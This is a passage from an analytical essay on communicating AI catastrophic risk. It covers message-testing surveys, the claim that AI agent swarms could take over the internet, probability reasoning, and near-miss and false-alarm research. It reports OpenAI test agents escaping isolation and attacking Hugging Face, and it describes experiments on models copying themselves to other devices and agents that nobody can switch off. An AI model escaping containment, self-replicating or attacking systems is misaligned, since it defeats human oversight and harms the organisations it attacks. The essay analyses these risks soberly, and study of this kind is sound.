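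The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). A simple way to score a message is to subtract its worst votes from its best votes, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message with 1,200 best votes and 500 worst votes would score about +0.2.

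When asked to rate each message, some people give them all high ratings. This method prevents that by having people choose between messages, which is also easier than putting all 18 in order.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive and ranked it fourth of the six themes.

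But maximum difference scaling only ranks messages against one another and doesn't measure how well any of them works. Respondents pick the most and least compelling message in every question, so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are. Someone whom all 18 messages would persuade to sign a petition still has to call some of them the least compelling, and so does someone whom none would persuade. Last place therefore shows only that people chose other messages over warnings about extinction, not that those warnings fail.

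The test also does not measure belief. Someone who is certain that AI could kill everyone might still choose a message about jobs, because they know what they would ask their representative to do about them. Trippenbach and colleagues also relied on people's predictions of what would make them act, and did not check whether anyone acted.

Each theme had three messages, so a single bad one could lower the average. This happened with the mental health theme, which would have averaged about zero without a message in which an AI therapist makes the speaker doubt what is real. Other messages about existential risk might have done better or worse than the three tested.

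The results also fit poorly with the explanation that people reject these messages because they cannot bear to think about death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though those weapons also kill people. The weapons messages may have done better because people know what such weapons do and that governments can restrict them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

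They recommend that campaigners start with jobs and children, then use the public's attention to win measures that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety testing, independent audits and legal liability. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They admit that the strategy could stall at something as narrow as age limits for chatbots. Their focus groups also showed a gap between worry and political action, even on jobs, the most persuasive theme. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

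### What warnings change

Other experiments measured what people believe after a warning rather than which message they prefer. The largest are three headline experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent.

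The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of AI's immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only hint that the headlines distracted people from those harms, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not find this effect, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

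A person can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes, but salience is relative. For AI to enter someone's top two issues, something like inflation or healthcare has to drop out.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked people whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it, which is closer to action than anything else in these experiments. The main text of their article does not give the results.

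Estimates of the risk rose at the Harvard event, and the audience, especially newcomers, also became more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not ask what anyone planned to do. Agreement that it should be a priority rose from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

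The question about global priorities greatly overstates how high AI ranks among voters' concerns. In a July 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. People can easily agree that something should be a priority when they don't have to say what should rank lower. When The Argument made voters choose, only 6% put AI in their top two.

The newest of these experiments, by Hou and colleagues, suggests that warnings may make people feel more helpless. Participants lost confidence in safety testing after reading about catastrophic risks. In terms of Witte's model, the articles may have raised perceived threat while lowering response efficacy, which would give people less reason to demand testing.

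The evidence also suggested that the articles had little or no effect on how much responsibility readers assigned to users, or to the companies that develop and deploy AI, when AI causes harm. But the questions were about particular incidents, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, so readers might still hold AI companies responsible for a catastrophe. Hou and colleagues did not measure action either.

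### Whether September 2026 changed the answer

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing, and they thought most people would dismiss warnings about extinction. That prediction is hard to defend after the polls of September 2026, in which large majorities expressed concern or saw at least a moderate risk. Most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had also followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, so the public was not avoiding the subject.

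The September polls do much less to weaken the finding that warning of extinction is a poor way to get people to act, because none of them asked people to compare extinction with jobs or children as a reason to contact a representative. According to SmarterArticles, 48% of people in the Politico poll thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted development to pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. That is substantial support for a drastic policy, but telling a pollster you want a pause takes little effort.

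SmarterArticles argues that belief in the danger rose in September but behaviour did not change. Its most striking evidence is a London march past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. About 300 people came to what the organisers called the largest AI safety protest ever held. But the march took place on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people responded to the September warnings. Showing that behaviour did not change would require comparing donations, letters to Congress or membership of campaign groups before and after the warnings.

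Some politicians did act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 23 September, though they had announced it before Coxon resigned. Trump's voluntary agreement with the AI companies followed within days. These events show that political attention can rise without a mass movement, but not that voters demanded action.

The September warnings also differed from the messages in Seismic's test. They came from named insiders, one of whom had resigned, and they referred to an actual attack by AI agents. Amodei also proposed specific remedies. Research on fear appeals suggests that a believable remedy makes a warning more effective, but Seismic's test cannot show whether adding one would move the extinction message out of last place. A better experiment would give one group a warning about extinction alone, a second group the same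 warning with a specific bill, and a third group a message about jobs, then count how many people in each group contacted their representatives.

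## Could AI cause a near-total loss of internet service?

Amodei's warning about the internet is easier to examine than most predictions of an AI catastrophe because it gives a timeframe and engineers can debate its technical claims. In his essay of 12 September 2026, he worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of devices that someone controls without their owners' permission, and a persistent one is one that defenders cannot easily remove. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), hackers typically build botnets from poorly secured gadgets such as television boxes and security cameras, and use them to send spam or flood a company with bogus traffic.

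Amodei's claim covers March to September 2027, so the internet's survival to December 2026 is no evidence against it. Survival past September 2027 would be only weak evidence, because he wrote about what a swarm could do, not what one would do. Controlled tests of what agents can do are a better check on his claim than waiting, and Anthropic published some in October.

Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported the figure as billions, but cyberattacks have already caused that much damage. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI named NotPetya as potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, at $10 billion. Amodei's figure is at least 20 times as large.

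In 2025, Halstead treated this history as a reason for calm. It is a sensible place to start, but Halstead's figures come from a time when skilled hackers were scarce, so they are a poor guide to future damage if AI removes that constraint. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argued that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects, mainly because attackers could not assemble enough experts. Sulmeyer expected AI agents to ease that shortage.

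### Four outcomes that people confuse

Security specialists criticized Amodei's claim within days, partly because he had not explained what a takeover would involve. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thought taking over the entire internet was nearly impossible and that it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. The phrase could mean at least four things.

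Amodei described a takeover of machines. If agents hijacked a billion devices, many owners might not notice, because the agents would need working connections to spread and coordinate. People would lose service only if the agents, or someone directing them, used the machines to attack the networks or broke something by accident.

In a wide outage, people lose service, perhaps in one region or from one large provider, for anything from an hour to several weeks. An attack, a mistake or a power cut can cause one without anyone taking control of anything. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AI agents could paralyse the internet, but he told CBS News in *Could AI really take over the internet?* that they could in theory cut off a particular area.

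Networks could also keep running but become too unsafe to use. A bank that could no longer tell its customers' instructions from those of AI agents impersonating them might close its online service until it could, even though every cable and router still worked. If hospitals, shops and power companies did the same, people would suffer much of the harm of an outage.

Finally, governments might disconnect networks deliberately to contain the agents. People would then lose service because other people had decided that they should.

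Someone who hears that AI could take over the internet may imagine a total outage, decide that this is absurd, and dismiss what was actually a warning about hijacked computers. It is just as wrong to treat evidence that AI could build a botnet as evidence that the whole internet is about to fail.

### How the internet holds together

The internet is made up of separately run networks, belonging to organisations such as phone companies and universities. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, puts their number at about 200,000. Each network sends neighbouring networks a list of the addresses it can reach, and data passes from one network to the next until it arrives. If a route fails, the data can usually take another.

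The domain name system is a shared directory that translates the names people type into the numerical addresses machines use. Twelve organisations run its top level through nearly 2,000 servers around the world, and many other machines keep copies of the entries. The networks meet physically at more than 1,000 exchange points, and hundreds of submarine cables carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. A few exchange points handle a disproportionate share of the traffic, but large companies also have private connections.

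The best argument against a total collapse rests on this structure. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that the internet's routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. "That diversity is a defense," Misra said, adding that there is no central switch to flip. Engineers designed the internet to survive the loss of any part, and in Misra's view that protection is the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI model.

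Misra's argument is weaker for online services, because many of them rely on the same few companies. In 2016, criminals used a botnet called Mirai to attack Sony's PlayStation Network. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, they also hit Dyn, which ran part of the address directory for many American websites. Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter went offline for many users in the United States and parts of Europe. The networks still worked, but people's computers could not look up the websites' addresses.

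In July 2024, a faulty software update from a single cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies, news outlets, small businesses and government offices around the world, according to Business Standard. The update, which was not an attack, crashed computers that ran the firm's software, and the organisations that depended on those computers had to stop work or switch to paper. The failure was enormous, but it was nowhere near a total loss of internet service, and most people could still go online.

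Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. Popular apps create the same weakness, since a variety of routers gives little protection when so many people use the same app. Researchers had already used AI to help build a program that could spread between WeChat accounts without anyone clicking on anything.

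The internet's design makes a near-total loss of service very hard to cause, but large partial failures are fairly easy to cause because many services depend on a few companies. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update caused widespread outages without any attacker.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to METR's investigation, as summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

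OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that it was an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Misra agreed, saying that the security was extremely lax and that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had trained them to do.

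The incident can be both a case of negligence and a warning about the agents themselves. Negligence explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Misra's explanation, that training had rewarded such behaviour, is not reassuring, because it means a company can produce dangerous agents without intending to.

Guerrero-Saade's point limits what the incident proves about the agents' ability, because getting through weak defences does not show that they could get through strong ones. Amodei's forecast depends on a much more capable swarm, which he expects because of the speed of AI progress.

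If negligence was the main cause, the obvious remedy is better isolation. Engineers know how to provide it, but everyone who runs such agents would have to do so. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### Whether a swarm could find enough computing power

Critics' most concrete objection in September was about hardware. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that an internet takeover was unlikely anytime soon because today's smartest models need massive data centres just to run, and few places could host them. Similarly, Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas thought criminals would not pose that danger until they had dedicated computing power for long enough.

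Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, described this need as a "leash". Once criminals have hijacked the devices in an ordinary botnet, they can run it for almost nothing, but an AI swarm needs a model to make its decisions. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company that sells the model can notice and cut off the swarm's access. If the swarm uses a model that anyone can download, someone still has to pay for the chips to run it.

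AI agents could escape human control by stealing computing power, and on 12 October Anthropic published experiments on how they might do so. The Korea Times reports that in these tests a malicious agent could combine the computing power of many cheap devices to run other AI models. Models with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves to new machines, but could not reliably complete the whole process. GLM-5.2 and more capable models did complete it, but only on a simplified network with some security measures removed. Anthropic did not show that a model could spread through commercial data centres.

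Thickstun said the fears would seem more realistic if there were evidence, even theoretical, that models could replicate themselves on other systems. This is reasoned doubt because it names evidence that would count against it. Some of that evidence now exists, in Anthropic's tests and in a laboratory study reported in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. But experts in that article pointed out that the largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and that moving so much data around a monitored network would look suspicious.

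The dispute therefore depends on how capable small models become. No current model is both capable enough to do the whole job and small enough to run on a cheap device such as a television. Anthropic calculated that small models could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have predicted the summer of 2027. Both dates fall before the end of Amodei's window.

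Even then, a model that can copy itself might not spread far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a swarm starts with 1,000 devices and each takes over an average of 1.5 others before someone cleans it up. After ten rounds, the newest generation would have about 58,000 devices (1,000 × 1.5^10). If each device took over an average of only 0.8 others, that generation would have about 107, and the swarm would be dying out. Anthropic thought a swarm on low-powered hardware could take days to complete parts of the process. If a round took a week, defenders would have ten weeks to push the average below one.

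Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied botnets for years, expects self-replicating models to arrive but doubts that they will be as new or as serious as Anthropic suggests. He notes that Anthropic's test network was artificial and the break-ins were trivial. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new kind. AI could automate that work, which would weaken Misra's argument from diversity, though Bailey does not think Anthropic has convincingly shown that it can. He expects AI to make existing kinds of attack cheaper rather than create new ones.

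In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University called the likelihood unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". It is reasonable to suspect exaggeration from a company about to sell shares, but Bailey's criticisms are more useful because other researchers can test them.

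### Agents that nobody can switch off

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of new technology, worries about AI agents that leave their developer's computers. Once an agent runs on hardware the developer does not control, he told the Associated Press, "there's no one to turn you off". The hardware's owner might be taking payment for its use, or might not know the agent is there.

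The lack of a central switch, which Misra counts as a defence, would also help such agents. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver told Global News that defenders might have no single point at which to stop an AI program that is spread over many machines and needs no central service. A botnet whose parts can work without one another would be hard to destroy for the same reason the internet is.

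A swarm that is hard to destroy may still be stoppable. Anthropic suggested that internet providers warn customers whose devices are infected and limit them to a short list of safe websites, which worked well against Mirai. It also pointed to Britain's ban on easily guessed default passwords. Bailey recommends similarly ordinary measures: installing updates, isolating devices from one another and using good passwords. But schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to improve their defences, according to the Associated Press, so many of them will not be ready if the swarm arrives in 2027.

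Aguirre also compared rogue agents to an invasive species, which can displace native plants and animals. He concluded that "in principle, yes, AI could take over the internet". The comparison better fits an internet that is too unsafe to use than one that has stopped working, because an ecosystem full of invasive species is still alive.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, worries more about an industrial accident caused by an out-of-control AI than about the loss of the whole internet. He told CBS News that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could happen on a bigger scale, and that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". He thinks agents lack the common sense to know what people assume without saying, so an agent told to test a system's security might break the system.

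Vardi's point affects what counts as a catastrophe. If agents shut down hospitals and electricity for weeks in several countries, vital services would have collapsed even if most websites stayed up. So someone could agree with Misra about the internet and still expect an AI catastrophe.

### Disconnecting the internet on purpose

Vermeer considered whether the United States could shut down the global internet to stop an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The aim would be to keep the AI from copying itself further and its copies from working together.

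A near-total loss of internet service would cause immense harm because banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the machinery of power and water systems depend on the internet. Vermeer concluded that a shutdown without preparation would cause massive economic damage and significantly harm people's well-being.

A shutdown would probably also fail. It would need many companies and governments to cooperate at once, and Vermeer judged that physically disconnecting everything in time would be impossible. Partial measures aimed at routing or the directory might hinder people more than the AI, since a capable AI could find other routes and does not need names to find addresses. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to organise its removal from every infected machine without the internet.

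These findings support Misra. If the American government could not reliably turn off the internet, a swarm would struggle to do so too. The comparison is not exact, because Vermeer considered only what one country could do at short notice, and a swarm would not need anyone's permission. Still, the obstacles Vermeer describes are mostly spare connections and sheer numbers, which would hinder any attacker.

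Officials might order a partial disconnection anyway, perhaps without knowing who or what was behind the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far in the scenario. The exercise is evidence about how ready governments are, but it assumed the attack and so can't show how likely one is.

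### How a small difference in outlook becomes a large one

Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Notch complained to Sabin that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how to get from the concept to reality. That is a fair demand, and one way to meet it is to split the scenario into steps and give each a probability:

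1. By September 2027, there are AI agents able to take over most of the machines on the internet.
2. A swarm of these agents escapes human control and tries to do so.
3. It succeeds before defenders can stop it.
4. The takeover causes a near-total loss of internet service.

The probability of the whole scenario is the product of the four steps' probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A reader who gives each step 70% gets 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), while one who gives each step 20% gets 0.16%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 3.5 at each step and by a factor of 150 overall.

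The two readers can disagree this widely without either being foolish or in denial. Few people know enough to judge all four steps, so they rely on a general feeling about AI for the rest, which pushes all of a person's answers in the same direction. If the two readers judged each step separately, leaning towards danger on some and safety on others, their conclusions would be much closer.

| Steps given 70% | Steps given 20% | Probability of the whole scenario |
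|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 24% |
| 3 | 1 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.56% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.16% |

The evidence for the steps is very uneven, so someone who gives every step the same number is probably rating AI in general rather than judging each step. OpenAI's agents have already escaped control and attacked a company, which is good evidence that the second step could happen. The first step depends on a forecast, and the third depends on how well defenders perform against something they have never faced. The fourth has the least support, because it conflicts with the internet's design and the swarm would lose its own connections.

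Amodei claimed only the first step. A reader who assigns each step a 70% probability thinks he is probably right but still expects the internet to survive. An engineer who explains that the internet cannot collapse is therefore addressing the fourth step, not Amodei's claim.

The first three steps are enough to produce the botnet, which Amodei estimated would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The sceptical reader puts the chance of all three at 0.8%. If the damage were $200 billion, the expected loss would be $1.6 billion, which would justify spending a fair amount on prevention. This reader could therefore dismiss the idea of a near-total loss of internet service and still support better passwords and outside inspectors.

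Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, new evidence can also seem to have little effect on a sceptic. Suppose that Anthropic's October tests persuade the second reader to raise their estimate for the first step from 20% to 40%. That is a big change of mind about AI, but the probability of the whole scenario rises only from 0.16% to 0.32%. A campaigner might call this denial, even though the reader took the evidence seriously and calculated correctly.

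### When multiplying makes a danger look too small

Anyone can make a danger look negligible by dividing it into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities. Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%, and people rarely feel confident enough to assign a step 99%. The writer chooses the number of steps, so a low result may reflect that choice.

People also tend to forget that the steps are connected. An AI able to hijack most of the world's machines would probably also be good at escaping control and evading defenders. Suppose a reader gives the first step a 20% chance, and each of the other three a 60% chance if the first happens. The chance of all four is then 4.3%, which is 27 times the 0.16% they would get by giving every step 20%.

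The biggest omission is other routes to the same harm. The four steps cover only the case where a misaligned swarm hijacks most machines and the internet then fails. But most people who fear that outcome probably care less about how it happens than about losing hospitals, payments and electricity for weeks. Criminals or a hostile government could cause those losses by directing agents themselves. An attack on one large provider could cause some of them without a botnet, and so could a panicked official who ordered a disconnection.

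If there are five such routes, independent of one another and each with a 2% probability (an invented figure), the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. Including the sceptical reader's 0.16% for the original story barely changes that total. Someone who correctly judged that story very unlikely, but examined no others, would therefore have had no good reason to feel safe.

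This error is easier to make about AI than about familiar dangers, because warnings about AI usually describe a single vivid scenario. A critic finds the weakest step and shows that it probably would not happen. That refutes the wider danger only if every other route to it needs the same step. Getting enough computing power may be such a step for swarms that run on stolen hardware, but not for a government with its own data centres.

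Adding routes can mislead as well. Someone can list 50 ways for the internet to fail and give each a 2% chance, which combine to 64% even if nobody has evidence for any of them. Some routes also have nothing to do with AI. If another faulty update grounds the world's aircraft in 2027, that will be a good reason to worry about depending on so few suppliers, but it won't show that Amodei was right about the swarm.

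## How outages, near misses and false alarms change concern

Two months after Amodei warned that AI agents might take over the internet, a technical fault grounded flights across the United States. The homeland security secretary then suggested on television that AI might be behind it and several other outages. An event like this can make people more or less worried about AI even if AI had nothing to do with it. Research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes suggests that the effect depends heavily on how people interpret the event.

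### Two ways to interpret a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but did little harm. According to Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, organisations often fail to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards.

The two researchers and Matthew Cronin later tested the effect of near misses with hypothetical floods and hurricanes. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that, in the flood scenario, people who had narrowly escaped damage chose less insurance than people who had not, and some chose none. In the hurricane scenario, people who had escaped an earlier storm by luck were less willing to evacuate. Professional risk experts made the same choices as the general public.

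A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more precautions when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. When they thought of it as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks. According to the summary in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), the pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

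Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" near misses from "vulnerable" ones. If a mudslide stops at a row of trees just above a house, the owner may conclude that the house is well protected (resilient) or that only the trees saved it (vulnerable). Dillon believes that a near miss mainly changes how dangerous the hazard feels, not how likely people think it is. If that also applies to AI, a person could worry less after a harmless incident while keeping the same p(doom), and the change would show up in a poll about concern but not in one about probability.

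Some people tend to interpret near misses the same way, whatever the event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people, that measures this tendency. Their scores helped predict how they responded to an imaginary near miss.

Evidence from a real near miss is less clear. In 2019 Hurricane Dorian, a Category 5 storm, approached Florida but didn't make landfall there. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas during the five days when the storm threatened them, and 255 of the same households several months later. People were less worried about flooding after the storm had missed. But most people would worry less once a hurricane had gone, and the study had no comparison group that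 Dorian had hit, so it can't show that the near miss made anyone complacent.

People are sometimes right to feel safer after a near miss. If a building's sprinklers put out a fire, the owner has learned that the sprinklers work. But a driver who falls asleep and wakes up unhurt on the hard shoulder was lucky, and has learned only that they can fall asleep at the wheel. To interpret a near miss correctly, including the attack on Hugging Face, people need to know whether a safeguard or luck prevented the disaster.

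### How strong the cry-wolf effect is

Many forecasters fear a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard too many false alarms ignore a true one. Tornado warnings are a good test of this, because about three quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms.

The strongest evidence for the effect comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

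That study counted casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a warning, what they had done. They estimated that in counties where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, people's odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower.

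But most of these people hadn't noticed the false alarms. On a scale from one (never) to ten (very frequent), 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as a one or a two, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how frequent people there thought false alarms were. False alarms seem unlikely to reduce trust if people don't notice them, so the counties may have differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

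A larger study did not find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that the actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, on average, nearly 90% of warnings in these counties were false alarms, so the study is weak evidence about places where false alarms are rare.

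Studies of other hazards have also found little or no effect from false alarms. In July 1996 some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. A study that Dillon cites found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. In Japan, *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* analysed a survey of 419 residents after a heavy-rain warning in 2023 and found no significant effect.

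All these studies compared people who lived in different places or held different views, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) avoided this problem with an online experiment on 2,000 people in Britain. Participants played ten rounds, each representing a season. In each round they received 500 points, saw a forecast of how likely extreme weather was, and said how many points they would pay for protection. Their choices affected how much money they earned.

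One group received accurate forecasts, which still produced false alarms in 13% of the first nine seasons. This is because a 70% chance of extreme weather leaves a 30% chance of none. A second group received exaggerated forecasts and had false alarms in 48% of seasons. A third received forecasts that were too reassuring, so extreme weather often struck without warning. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast. The table shows the average number of points people would then pay.

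| Earlier forecasts | If warned in season ten | If not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many missed disasters | 349 | 202 |

People trusted warnings a little less after frequent false alarms. The amount they would pay after a warning fell by about 8%, a small effect (0.2 standard deviations), and was still far more than people who received no warning would pay.

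The cry-wolf effect is therefore probably real but usually small. A small effect can still kill people in a tornado, but it does not support the claim that one mistaken warning about AI would stop the public from listening to the next.

The effect could be weaker or stronger for warnings about AI than for tornado warnings. People under a tornado warning need to shelter only briefly, and they soon learn whether a tornado came. Slowing AI development would require a much larger sacrifice, so people might be less forgiving if the danger turned out not to be real. But many warnings about AI have no deadline, so nobody can say when they have proved wrong.

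### What to conclude when a deadline passes

Some alarms include a time frame. In May 2026, BBC Science Focus said the internet could collapse within months. By early December it had not collapsed. The more likely a source said an event was, the more its failure to happen should count against the alarm.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a source has found a real danger and a 50% chance that there is no danger. If the source gave a 10% chance of disaster by the deadline and no disaster happens, the reader's belief that the danger was real should fall only to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95), because a quiet outcome was likely either way. If the source had given a 90% chance, that belief should fall to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55).

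Several quiet outcomes together are stronger evidence than one. If the same source gave ten such warnings about separate events, each with a 10% chance, and nothing happened after any of them, belief should fall to about 26%. If a source says only that something "could" happen, without giving a probability, readers can't check in this way whether it was right or wrong to worry.

### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

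If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the outcome looks the same as if there had never been any danger. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, from an association of workplace health specialists, compares a safety professional to someone who snaps their fingers to keep elephants away. Since there are no elephants, other people conclude the snapping is unnecessary.

The best-known example is the year 2000 problem. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would treat "00" as 1900. Banks might miscalculate interest, and power stations or air traffic control might fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by most estimates, finding and repairing the faulty programs, and very little went wrong on the day.

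Many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax or that consultants had exaggerated it for money. Their best argument was that Italy and Russia had prepared much less than the United States and Britain but also had few serious problems. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, countries that made fewer of them should have suffered more.

Defenders of the repairs replied that the comparison was unfair. Countries that prepared late often relied less on computers, could copy solutions that others had already worked out, and used software that American suppliers had repaired for all their customers. Engineers could also show that the fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. Some faults went unrepaired, including one in a Sheffield hospital computer that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and wrongly put more than 150 of them in the low-risk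 group for Down's syndrome.

Both sides were probably partly right. Some repairs prevented serious failures, while others fixed trivial faults that could have waited until they appeared. The lack of a disaster could not show how much of the work was necessary. The clock tests were better evidence because they showed what would have happened to a particular system without the repair.

The same dispute is likely over AI. If companies slow down and improve their safeguards, and no swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027, when Amodei's window closes, his critics can say that he invented the danger and his supporters can say that the safeguards worked. Supporters could defend any false alarm this way, so they should have to show what the safeguards stopped. The nearest equivalent to setting the clock forward is to run the same agents on an isolated network with and without the safeguards,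 and to publish the results before anyone knows the outcome.

### The outages of November 2026

On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's email service, Outlook, had an outage. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted takeoffs nationwide. The following Monday, systems failed at United Airlines and several large banks, including JPMorgan Chase.

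The FAA's failure did the most damage. The Straits Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* reports that a contractor, L3Harris, had installed a new router at a remote radio site in Arkansas. The network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded older equipment and disrupted radio communications and radar at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports.

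Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights as a result, according to that report. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the FAA's lower count of about 12,462 for that day, and the fault did not cause all of those cancellations.

In an interview on Fox News on 16 November, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98% certain that the country was not under cyberattack. He then passed on a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry, who suspected "SI", or super intelligence. According to the contact, AI programs that write and repair their own code were setting off further changes in older systems that could not keep up. Mullin said the theory "kind of makes sense to me". Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he offered no technical evidence.

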